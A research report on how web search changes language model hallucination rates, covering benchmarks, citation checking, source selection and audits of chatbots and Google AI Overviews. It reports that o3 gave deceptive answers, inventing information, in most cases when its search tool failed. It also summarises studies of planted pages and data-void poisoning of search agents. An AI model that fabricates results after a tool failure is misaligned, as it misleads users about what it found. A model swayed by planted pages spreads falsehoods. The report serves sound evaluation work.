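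On biographies, browsing lowered the error rates of gpt-5-thinking and o3 by about the same proportion, so the large gap between them remained. On all three sets of questions, gpt-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors per claim than o3 with browsing. Someone using o3 at the time would have lowered the error rate more by switching to gpt-5-thinking than by turning on search.

OpenAI also tested two non-reasoning models, but only without browsing. GPT-4o had claim-level error rates of 0.9% on LongFact-Concepts, 1.1% on LongFact-Objects and 5.6% on FActScore. Even with browsing, o3's error rates were several times higher on both LongFact sets and no better on FActScore. On SimpleQA, by contrast, o3 without search was more accurate than GPT-4o. GPT-4o's answers on LongFact and FActScore may have been more cautious and left out uncertain details, but this is a guess because OpenAI has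 not published the number of claims per answer for these tests.

Longer answers could also explain part of the reductions, since extra true claims lower the rate without removing any errors. On LongFact-Objects, o3's rate fell by a factor of about 1.55 (7.9 ÷ 5.1), so its answers with browsing would contain as many false claims as before if they contained 55% more claims overall. On biographies, they would need to contain more than four times as many claims, which is implausible, so the improvement there is almost certainly real.

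### Errors that remained in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI ran its test on typical ChatGPT prompts only with browsing available, so the results can't be used to calculate how much browsing lowered the error rate.

| Model | Incorrect claims (%) | Responses with a major error (%) | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
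| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 |

More than one in five of o3's responses contained a major factual error, even though the model could search the web. Based on the first and last columns, we can estimate that o3 made about 1.1 incorrect claims of any kind per response, compared with 1.0 for GPT-4o, 0.6 for gpt-5-main and 0.3 for gpt-5-thinking. Part of gpt-5-main's improvement over GPT-4o came from making fewer claims overall, since it also made about one fewer correct claim per response.

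Major errors fell more than errors in general. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of incorrect claims fell by 65% and the share of responses with a major error fell by 78%. For the non-reasoning models, the reductions were 26% and 44%. Either the newer models' mistakes were less serious, or they more often occurred in the same response.

o3's rates here were higher than on LongFact or FActScore with browsing, where about 5% of its claims were false. The graders and instructions differed, but the prompts probably matter as well. Encyclopedic questions about well-documented people and things are easier to look up than much of what people ask a chatbot.

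### Long answers that must cite their sources

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to stay difficult for models with search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The questions on research come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30. One of the legal questions asks whether a court should admit testimony that, the night before the alleged crime, the defendant spoke of visiting his mother a thousand miles away.

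After the model answers, a second language model writes a natural follow-up question, and then another, for three turns in all. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

An automatic judge based on GPT-5 mini then extracts claims with their citations and searches for the sources. Earlier graders often relied on the snippets in a list of search results, but this one opens web pages and PDFs and selects up to about 1,500 words that seem most relevant to the claim. It can find reference failures, where the cited source does not exist or its details are wrong, and content failures, where the source exists but does not support the claim. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The citation leads to the right paper, but according to the paper, the answers should not change over time.

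A claim with either fault counts as a hallucination. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three subjects that call for citations, and checked up to five claims per answer. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge assessed each of those responses as a whole. It marked a response as hallucinated if the code installed or imported a package that does not exist, or called a function that does not exist or does not work the way the code used it.

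They tested two models both with and without search. The figures are percentages of claims, or of responses for programming.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 → 33.0 | 33.5 → 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 → 29.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 → 29.2 | 74.0 → 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 → 29.0 | 32.2 → 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 → 30.2 | 53.8 → 38.2 |

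Web search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and lowered it by 29% for GPT-5.2. This average is rough because it mixes shares of claims with shares of responses. The rate rose in two cases, by 3.3 points for Opus 4.5 on programming (600 responses) and by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on legal cases (roughly 1,500 claims). Chance could easily account for both increases, but the samples are large enough that it is unlikely to have hidden a substantial improvement.

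These rates are much higher than those in the GPT-5 card, mainly because HalluHard is stricter. It counts a true claim as a hallucination if the citation is wrong or the source supports the claim only in part. Without search, the model has to produce titles, authors and years from memory. Some of the improvement with search therefore comes from more accurate bibliographic details rather than truer claims.

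#### How far to trust the judge

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours each checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of the references and, in 92.5% of cases, on whether the source supported the claim. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the support decisions, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE, an older grader that reads only snippets. On 100 legal claims, a human checker agreed with the judge on 94% of the references and 86% of the content.

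Most disagreements over content were about how strict to be. The judge rejected one claim because the cited book did not contain its sample questions word for word, although it did contain the idea. In a legal case it made the opposite mistake, accepting a general rule about puns in trademarks that the court had never stated. It could also be too strict about references, and rejected a physics article because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645. Errors like these could shift the rates by several points, but are very unlikely to explain the 54-point gap between Opus 4.5's two results on research questions.

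#### Real sources that do not support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. With web search, reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. What they call content-grounding failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

The content failures apparently include the reference failures. Under its published instructions for legal cases, the judge must fail a claim on content whenever the reference fails, and its instructions for research questions are similar. Subtracting the reference failures leaves the claims whose cited source is real but does not support them.

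| Share of all claims (%) | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source missing or misdescribed | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Real source, claim not supported | 45.3 | 22.5 | 45.7 | 45.2 |

By this estimate, search halved content failures for Opus 4.5 but left them almost unchanged for GPT-5.2. With search, more of GPT-5.2's claims cited a real source, and the share of those claims that lacked support fell from 64% to 48%. Even so, nearly half of all its claims still cited a real source that did not support them. This is arguably harder to notice than an invented source, which a quick search exposes.

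Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they retrieved, according to Fan and colleagues. GPT-5.2 may therefore have cited papers after seeing little more than their abstracts. The judge may also have exaggerated the difference, since a 1,500-word excerpt is more likely to omit the relevant passage from a long paper than from an encyclopedia entry.

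Fan and colleagues report results with search for only two models, each from a different company. They had to leave out Google's search tool for Gemini because their judge could not open the links it returned, and the open models they tested had no built-in search.

#### Thinking, effort and later turns

HalluHard also provides evidence on whether reasoning itself increases hallucination. Without search, turning thinking on lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate was 75.8% without thinking and 76.8% with it. In Python, however, GPT-5's rate rose from 28.7% to 34.7% with thinking, and GPT-5.2's from 22.7% to 30.0%. With around 150 responses per programming language, neither increase is conclusive on its own.

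More thinking did not steadily lower the hallucination rate. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with thinking off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three of its settings. Both models cited more sources as they thought for longer, which gave them more opportunities for error. GPT-5.2 did better on legal cases at high effort without search (25.7%) than at its default medium effort with search (35.6%).

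Hallucination rates also rose during a conversation in the three subjects with citations. The model's earlier answers stay in its context, and some of the mistakes carry over. For research questions without search, later turns repeated between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn, depending on the model. In programming, rates fell, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower, moving from building a whole program to repairing one function.

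### Abstention when search is available

A model with a search tool has another reason to abstain when its searches turn up nothing useful. o3 abstained on 1.9% of questions in the memory test and 7.3% in FACTS Search. GPT-5 mini's abstention rate fell from 67.6% to 22.5%, presumably because search supplied many of the answers it lacked. The two tests used different questions, so neither change can be attributed to search alone.

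Models that readily guess from memory can also guess when they have search. GPT-5 mini and o4-mini both answered about two-thirds of the search questions correctly. On the rest, GPT-5 mini mostly abstained, while o4-mini mostly gave a wrong answer. Overall, GPT-5 mini answered 9.6% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 26.6% for o4-mini. The two models had differed in the same way on SimpleQA without search.

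OpenAI tested how models respond when web search fails by disabling the browsing tool, or making it return error codes, and then asking questions that required it. o3 gave a deceptive response in 61% of cases, a category that includes inventing the information it had failed to retrieve. gpt-5-thinking did so in 11%. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with broken tools and rewarded it for admitting failure, so the lower figure may partly reflect practice on similar problems. A failed search evidently did not stop o3 from hallucinating, and the user may have assumed that it had found the answer online.

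Fan and colleagues studied which questions make models abstain. They wrote 350 short questions on art, research, geography, history and science. For art and research, they could compare real but obscure items with invented ones, using the same question templates. For example, they asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a little-known work by Abir Karmakar, and asked which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, an invented work by an invented artist, Aisha K. Belmonte.

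The models tended to abstain on the invented items and to hallucinate about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure items leave enough traces in the training data to seem familiar but too few to supply the answer, while invented items leave none. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with thinking on, especially about obscure items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

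Obscure facts are also where search should help most, but a model that finds the name of a painting familiar may answer from memory without searching. Search could even do harm when the item is invented, because a search engine will usually return something for a painting that does not exist, such as works with similar titles, and the model has to recognise that none of them matches. None of these tests asked the same unanswerable questions with and without search, so they don't show whether it helps or harms more on such questions.

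### Skipped searches and shared sources

"Browsing enabled" means only that the model could search. OpenAI has not published how often its models did so in the LongFact and FActScore tests, and the remaining errors could come from answers written without a search. If a model searches for a share s of the questions, its overall rate is

rate with browsing = s × rate after searching + (1 − s) × rate from memory

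On biographies, o3's error rate was 5.7% overall and 24.2% when it answered from memory. Even if searching had removed every error, o3 would have had to search for at least 76% of the biographies to reach 5.7%. On LongFact-Objects, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 35%. The 5.1% error rate there could therefore mean that o3 searched every time and often misused what it found, or that it searched about a third of the time and made no mistakes when it did. The calculation assumes that the questions o3 answered without searching were as hard as the rest. Models probably skip searching when they find a question easy, in which case more of the errors come from answers written after a search.

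Another problem is that graders check claims against the same web the models search. If a model invents a date from memory, the grader will rarely find a page that agrees with it, but if the model copies a wrong date from a popular website, the grader may find the same website and mark the claim as true. For example, suppose 10% of a model's claims are false without search and 8% are false with it, and all the errors made with search are copied from web pages. If the grader catches 80% of the errors from memory but only 40% of the copied ones, the measured error rates would be 8% without search and 3.2% with it. Search would appear to remove 60% of the errors when it had removed only 20%.

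Tests with reference answers are less exposed to this because people check the answers in advance, although they too rely on web pages. HalluHard is more exposed than most because its judge checks whether the source cited by the model supports the claim. A false claim therefore passes if the cited page contains the same error.

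## How models choose the pages they rely on

A model that searches the web can read and cite a page accurately and still give a false answer if the page is wrong. The pages it relies on depend on the query, the search engine's ranking, which results the model opens and how it weighs them when they conflict.

### From the query to the answer

The wording of a query limits what a search can find. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Vatican sexual misconduct scandal in the summer of 2018. Searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" initially returned separate groups of pages with different ideological slants. A model that searched for only one of these phrases would have missed the other group. Models usually base their queries on the user's question, so a loaded phrase or false assumption can carry over into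 the search.

The search engine then ranks the pages and tends to favour recent ones. This can make false pages rank higher when a story is new. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people published false claims blaming left-wing groups before any official information was available. Searches for the town's name returned those claims.

Next, the model chooses which results to open, often from only a title, a web address and a snippet. Running many searches doesn't guarantee a wide range of sources. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that systems that search repeatedly and then write a long report often relied on surprisingly few pages for financial, medical and shopping questions. Ordinary users had written those pages and could edit them.

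A model may have to choose between pages that disagree, and its answer may not mention the disagreement. Someone looking at a list of search results might notice that it contains only blogs and fringe forums, but Guerra and colleagues point out that a fluent answer hides such warning signs.

### Which sites AI search cites

AI search often cites different sites from those in ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery audited 55,393 queries for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its ordinary results, according to *User First Intelligence* (2026). Nearly 30% of the domains cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of results shown with them. The searches behind each overview may explain part of this difference. Google told NPR, the American public radio network, that an overview can draw on several related background searches, according to NPR's *We tested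 how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

The overlap depends on how researchers count it. *User First Intelligence* also summarises a comparison of Google Search, AI Overviews and Google's Gemini on 11,500 queries, which used this measure:

Jaccard similarity = sources in both lists ÷ sources in at least one list

The average was below 0.2. Two lists of ten sources with three in common would score about 0.18, because they share 3 of 17 distinct sources. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) instead compared the 100 domains that each system cited most often across all queries. AI Overviews shared 68% of them with ordinary Google results, while OpenAI's search system shared only 25%. Two systems can have a high overall overlap but a low overlap on each query if they cite the same popular sites for different questions.

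Wikipedia was the most cited site in all three systems. It appeared for 81% of queries in ordinary results, 49% in OpenAI's system and 28% in AI Overviews. Ordinary results pages almost always list nine or ten sites, which gives Wikipedia more chances to appear.

The different sources that AI search cites are not necessarily worse. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google's generative systems were less likely than its ordinary search to cite government or educational institutions, but not significantly more likely to cite inherently bad sites, such as those with security threats. A site without security threats can still contain false claims, however. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) found that, for American shopping questions about consumer electronics, 92% of AI search results came from independent reviewers and publishers, compared with about 52% of Google's.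 The rest of Google's results came from companies' own sites and social media. The larger share of independent sources could be an improvement for someone choosing a camera.

*Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI systems rely on a small, overlapping set of sources for niche subjects. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since three chatbots that agree about an obscure company may all have used the same page. Counting the domains a tool cites also doesn't show whether it found the original article. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that the tools sometimes cited republished copies.

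### What makes a page convincing to a model

An early experiment, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), tested only the last step, in which a model weighs conflicting pages. The researchers had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on contentious subjects, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They used Google to find web pages for both answers and took the most relevant passage from each page, usually a few hundred words long. They then gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and it had to answer from these alone.

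Each passage faced at least five opposing passages, in both orders, because models can favour whichever text comes first or last. Its win-rate measured how often it prevailed:

win-rate = comparisons in which the model gave the passage's answer ÷ all comparisons with that passage

The passages most similar to the question won most often. This correlation was strong in all the models tested except GPT-4, the most capable of them. Wan and colleagues then had a language model edit the passages. Edits that made a passage more obviously about the question raised its win rate, even when its content barely changed. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone, which people often treat as signs of credibility, had no effect or lowered the win rate.

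The models also could not predict their own choices. Wan and colleagues asked them to rate how convincing a passage was from 1 to 5, and the ratings were only weakly related to the passages' win-rates. A chatbot's statement that a source is credible is therefore weak evidence that credibility influenced its answer.

The experiment could not test whether models prefer a trustworthy publisher, because the passages came without web addresses or dates. Missing dates also make some conflicts impossible to resolve. For example, one page may correctly describe Florida panthers as close to extinction, while a later page describes their recovery. Other pages only seemed to conflict. Two pages that disagree about whether coral snakes live in Africa could both be right, because some species live there and others live in the Americas.

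Reasoning models can detect a conflict between sources and still rely on the false one. *MIRAGE* (2025) describes a test about a plane crash in Pennsylvania. Reuters had reported five injured passengers, while a planted page cited nonexistent official bulletins to claim that nobody on board was hurt and that two pedestrians were injured. The model identified the disagreement but relied on the planted page because it appeared to cite official sources, and described the Reuters figures as possibly an early account. Unlike in the 2024 experiment, references made a false page more convincing here, though a single case cannot show how often this happens.

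### Experiments with planted pages

Dong and colleagues measured this on a larger scale with a benchmark called SafeSearch, which *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises. They added one unreliable website, written by a language model, to real search results in 300 test cases. They tested fixed search procedures, models that call a search tool themselves, and deep research systems. The highest success rate for the unreliable site was 90.5%, and false claims that were hard to verify did the most damage.

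This kind of success rate can include questions the system would have got wrong anyway. *DRNOISE* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which counts a false value only if the same system answered the question correctly without the misleading text.

SafeSearch also starts with the false page among the results, so it skips the ranking step. Guerra and colleagues tested the whole process using data voids, which are subjects on which the web has little or no reliable content. In their example, a parent asks whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. The product is a hoax with an invented name, so the only pages about it come from the people selling it.

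The researchers identified or created 56 data voids and published one page of their own for each. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in a neutral, excited or skeptical tone. The page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always with both its content and a link. The figure was 42.3% for pages on established sites and on new sites that the researchers had registered with search engines. It was far lower for pages on new sites that search engines had to discover on their own, at about 8% if those pages made up a third of the tests. Ranking and indexing therefore kept many false pages from reaching a model.

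The models added a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they used or cited, so roughly 22% of all answers repeated it without one. A skeptical question lowered the success rate only slightly. Guerra and colleagues could rule out a large effect of tone or choice of chatbot, such as halving the odds of success, but not a smaller one.

Evidence on whether longer thinking helps is mostly indirect. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini gave fewer wrong answers when it reasoned for longer with a search tool, but they did not plant false pages in their test. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that chatbots usually improve if the user asks them to look at the evidence again, though this comes from practical experience, not a controlled test. In the plane crash example, the model used its reasoning to explain the conflict away.

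### NewsGuard's audits of false news claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false stories, regularly tests how leading chatbots respond to false claims in the news. It asks about each claim in three ways. An innocent prompt asks neutrally about the claim, a leading prompt assumes it is true, and a malign prompt asks for help spreading it. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends these prompts as typical of how people use chatbots.

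NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. *Monthly AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives the results for December 2024. The last column below and the August share of correct rebuttals are calculated from the other columns.

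| Audit | Repeated the claim (%) | Declined to answer (%) | Rebutted the claim (%) | False share of answered prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 | 26 |
| December 2024 | 40 | 22 | 38 | 51 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 35 |

Chatbots gave more right answers and more wrong ones in August 2025 than a year earlier, as o3 did compared with o1. Per 100 prompts, they answered 31 more, with 14 more rebuttals and 17 more false answers. Their failure rate, which counts both false answers and refusals, fell from 49% to 35%, according to a NewsGuard press release (2025).

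NewsGuard attributes the increase in false claims to web search, which the companies had added during the year. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that the companies had also updated the chatbots to answer more prompts, and that both changes helped with some questions and hurt with others. The audits did not compare the same chatbot with search on and off. The claims tested also change between audits, which may explain why the rate was higher in December 2024 than in August 2025.

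According to The Decoder, Perplexity rebutted every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. The addition of search does not easily explain this change, because Perplexity was already a search product in 2024. Claude repeated false claims least often in August 2025, at 10%, followed by Gemini at about 17%. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the average for 11 chatbots at more than 28%.

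These averages combine very different rates for the three kinds of prompt. In a separate audit, *Mistral Repeats State-Sponsored Disinformation Half the Time When Prompted*, NewsGuard tested Le Chat, the French company Mistral's chatbot, on ten false claims from Russian, Iranian and Chinese sources. One was about an invented typhus outbreak on a French aircraft carrier. In English, Le Chat repeated the claims in 60% of its responses to leading prompts and 80% of its responses to malign ones. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* puts the rate for neutral prompts at about 10%. In French, the rates were 10% for neutral prompts, 70% for leading ones and 90% for malign ones.

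With a malign prompt, the user supplies a false claim and asks for text that promotes it. A chatbot that complies has failed to refuse, but it has not necessarily chosen a bad source. The rate for neutral questions is a better guide to source selection, but it comes from only ten questions, one of which got a false answer, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

The language of the question also matters. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the responses repeated a false claim or gave no answer.

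### Propaganda sites and gaps in coverage

Some sites publish so much that they are likely to turn up in searches. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Few people seem to read the sites directly, and The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a warning from the American Sunlight Project, a research group that suspects the network is aimed at chatbots and calls the tactic "LLM grooming".

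The Pravda network's articles could reach a chatbot through its training data or through a search. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate. They put 13 prompts repeatedly to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 responses. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

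Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard, five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned broad claims that reputable media had already debunked. All 34 citations of Pravda sites came in response to the first two groups. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite these sites because they find little else on the subject, not because the Pravda network has manipulated them.

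Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for not separating claims that a chatbot repeated from those it flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard generally defends its audits by saying that later tests give different results because reliable reporting has appeared in the meantime. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, after NewsGuard's report, so the timing may explain part of the difference.

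The two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles a year will often have the only page on an obscure claim, whether or not it is trying to influence chatbots. But publishing so much did not get its pages into answers on well-covered subjects. The chatbots' warnings were also sometimes weak. About a third of the 30 responses that cited a Pravda site without supporting its claim presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports".

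Models seem to reject false claims more often when reliable coverage of them exists. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and his colleagues found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. But fact-checkers may choose more prominent claims, which models could find easier to reject anyway. However, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, received misinformation from several models both before and after it had written about the false claims.

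### When only one page answers the question

In 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested an extreme case by publishing a page on his own website that falsely ranked him as the best hot dog eater among tech journalists (*I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*). ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview soon repeated the claim, he says in an interview with Scientific American (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*). Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that almost nobody searches for this subject, so one page could easily dominate the results.

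A test like this measures the web's coverage as much as the model. No page contradicted Germain, and a person using an ordinary search engine would have found nothing better, so the result is weak evidence of how models handle subjects with many good sources. The model was still wrong to present his boast as fact. It could have pointed out that the only source was the supposed champion's own website, or declined to name a winner.

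### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

Chatbots and search engines draw on the same web, so comparing them helps separate the model's contribution from the web's. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it, and all six chatbots corrected the false premise.

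The chatbots rebutted the false narratives about three-quarters of the time. According to Abu-Fadel, they left the narratives unchallenged in 12 of 180 responses (7%), while search engines did so on 18 of 120 results pages (15%). One of the four search engines was the Russian engine Yandex, so the 15% average may not describe Google or Bing.

The comparison also depends on how one counts partial failures. NPR called a response muddled if, for instance, it reached the right conclusion only after repeating the false premise. About a quarter of the chatbots' responses were either muddled or complete failures. A page of search results passed if it had at least one relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood. NPR's comparison therefore shows which tool more often leaves a false story unchallenged, but not which corrects it more clearly.

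AI summaries above search results did worse than either the chatbots or the ordinary links. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually rebutted the narrative. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and usually failed to rebut it. A summary that reaches the right conclusion may still contain details its sources do not support. In a separate audit, about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in their sources.

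In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to rebut a narrative than when it succeeded. Poor sources may have caused the errors, but obscure stories could also have led to both the errors and the use of those sources. Anthropic replied that it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed or sources conflict. Meta pointed to protections at every stage, including its filtering of training data. OpenAI referred to its published rules for model behaviour, which call for evidence from reliable sources.

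Google disputed NPR's method, arguing that many of the responses NPR counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. If the questions are as rare as Google says, the failure rates don't apply to searches in general, but they still describe the risk for someone who comes across one of these stories and looks it up. Microsoft said that it bases its answers on search results and encourages users to check the sources. After NPR shared the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them.

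## How models misread the pages they retrieve

A model can find a page with the right answer and still answer wrongly. In an audit of Google's AI Overviews, one question was which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found the right tourism website, but the overview named the Neuse River instead of the Little River, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Models can easily take the wrong detail from a page that gives two rivers, two dates or two people with similar names.

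Models also miss facts that are on the page. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's AI overview stated that there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him among 165 inductees. This case comes from The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

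Other errors occur when the retrieved text lacks the information needed to answer the question. The model may fill the gap from memory, or it may give a definite answer when the text doesn't support one. When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The answer linked to three pages: a Facebook post by Marley's daughter with photos but no opening date, an inexact travel blog, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. A careful answer based on these pages would have mentioned both years.

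Readers often cannot tell from a finished answer which of these errors occurred. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an overview that gave the right age at death for the baseball pitcher Dick Drago but the wrong date of death. The date could have come from the model's memory or from a misread page.

### Oumi's audit of Google's AI Overviews

These cases come from an audit that the New York Times requested from Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models. Oumi ran the 4,326 SimpleQA questions as Google searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The share of correct overviews rose from 85% to 91%, but of the correct overviews, the share that the linked sources did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

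Multiplying these figures gives the share of all overviews in each group:

| Overviews (%) | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54 | 40 |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31 | 51 |
| Wrong | 15 | 9 |

Oumi itself reports that 39% of overviews in February were both correct and fully supported, which agrees apart from rounding. Users therefore got more correct answers than in October, but fewer overviews that they could fully confirm from the cited text.

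For each question, Oumi's software ran the search, took a screenshot of the overview, converted the image to text and collected the cited sources. Most links in an overview lead to a specific passage on a page, and Oumi analysed only overviews where every link did this and it could find every passage. It used GPT-5 to judge whether the overview answered the question correctly, and HallOumi++, a model it built to detect hallucinations, to judge whether the cited passages supported each sentence.

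An overview counts as correct if it answers the question, but as fully supported only if the cited passages back every claim in it. An overview that gives the right year and links to a page confirming it can still not be fully supported because of one unsupported sentence about something else. The cited passages supported 67% of individual claims.

This standard also makes the result depend on the overview's length. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others. An overview with four claims then has a 34% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and one with eight has a 57% chance. If Gemini 3 wrote overviews twice as long as Gemini 2's, that alone could produce an increase like the one Oumi measured. Oumi does not report how long the overviews were.

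A more serious limitation is that HallOumi++ received only the cited passages and the titles and addresses of their pages. Gemini may have used other parts of those pages, or pages that the overview did not link to. Oumi acknowledges that it cannot know what text Google gives the model. According to the article in The Star, the linked websites did not completely support the overviews, but this method cannot show that, because a claim without support in the cited passage may have had support elsewhere on the same page.

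#### The AI checker

Oumi also had a person check some of the judgments. On 25 accurate overviews, it reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives. The sample is so small that, if each overview counts as one trial, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 11%. Oumi names GPT-4 and HallOumi as the models it checked by hand, although GPT-5 and HallOumi++ judged the overviews. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but outsiders cannot repeat the check because Oumi has not released HallOumi++.

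Still, a checker error of a few percentage points would not explain a rise from 37% to 56% unless the checker treated the two versions of Gemini differently. Random variation is a smaller concern because it largely averages out over thousands of questions, even though Google may produce a right and a wrong overview for the same search seconds apart.

#### Google's objections

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, said the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and that its questions are unlike real Google searches.

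The objection that SimpleQA contains incorrect information matters for the accuracy figures. If about 3% of its questions are faulty, as Wei and colleagues estimated, up to a third of the overviews that Oumi counted as wrong in February could have been right. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on the corrected version that Google prefers are within about 3% of each other. Faulty reference answers have little effect on the support figures, because HallOumi++ compared the overviews with the cited passages.

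The difference from real searches matters most for the claim that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of these is about 51 million. This calculation unrealistically assumes that every search produces an overview and that ordinary searches are as difficult as SimpleQA's questions. Oumi had to repeat some searches because no overview appeared, and SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one model had failed. As The Decoder notes, the audit also did not test whether users would have done better with ordinary search results.

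#### Why accuracy and support can move apart

Oumi suggests that Gemini 3's overviews contained more unsupported claims because models that think before answering may hallucinate more. Alternatively, the newer model may know more and add true facts from memory, which can make an overview more accurate but less well supported. The audit cannot separate these explanations because Google replaced the whole model and may have changed other parts of the system.

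Google's own test of Gemini 3 suggests that memory alone would not have been enough for 91% accuracy. The model gave incorrect information 28% of the time in that test, according to The Star. Google said AI Overviews were more accurate because they draw on its search engine.

### When the text does not settle the question

The Bob Marley question shows why researchers need to distinguish misreading from incomplete text. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a text sufficient if it allows a plausible, definite answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because he could live in Paris, Texas. Adding that he takes the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. The answer in the text does not have to be true, so a page with a wrong date can be sufficient.

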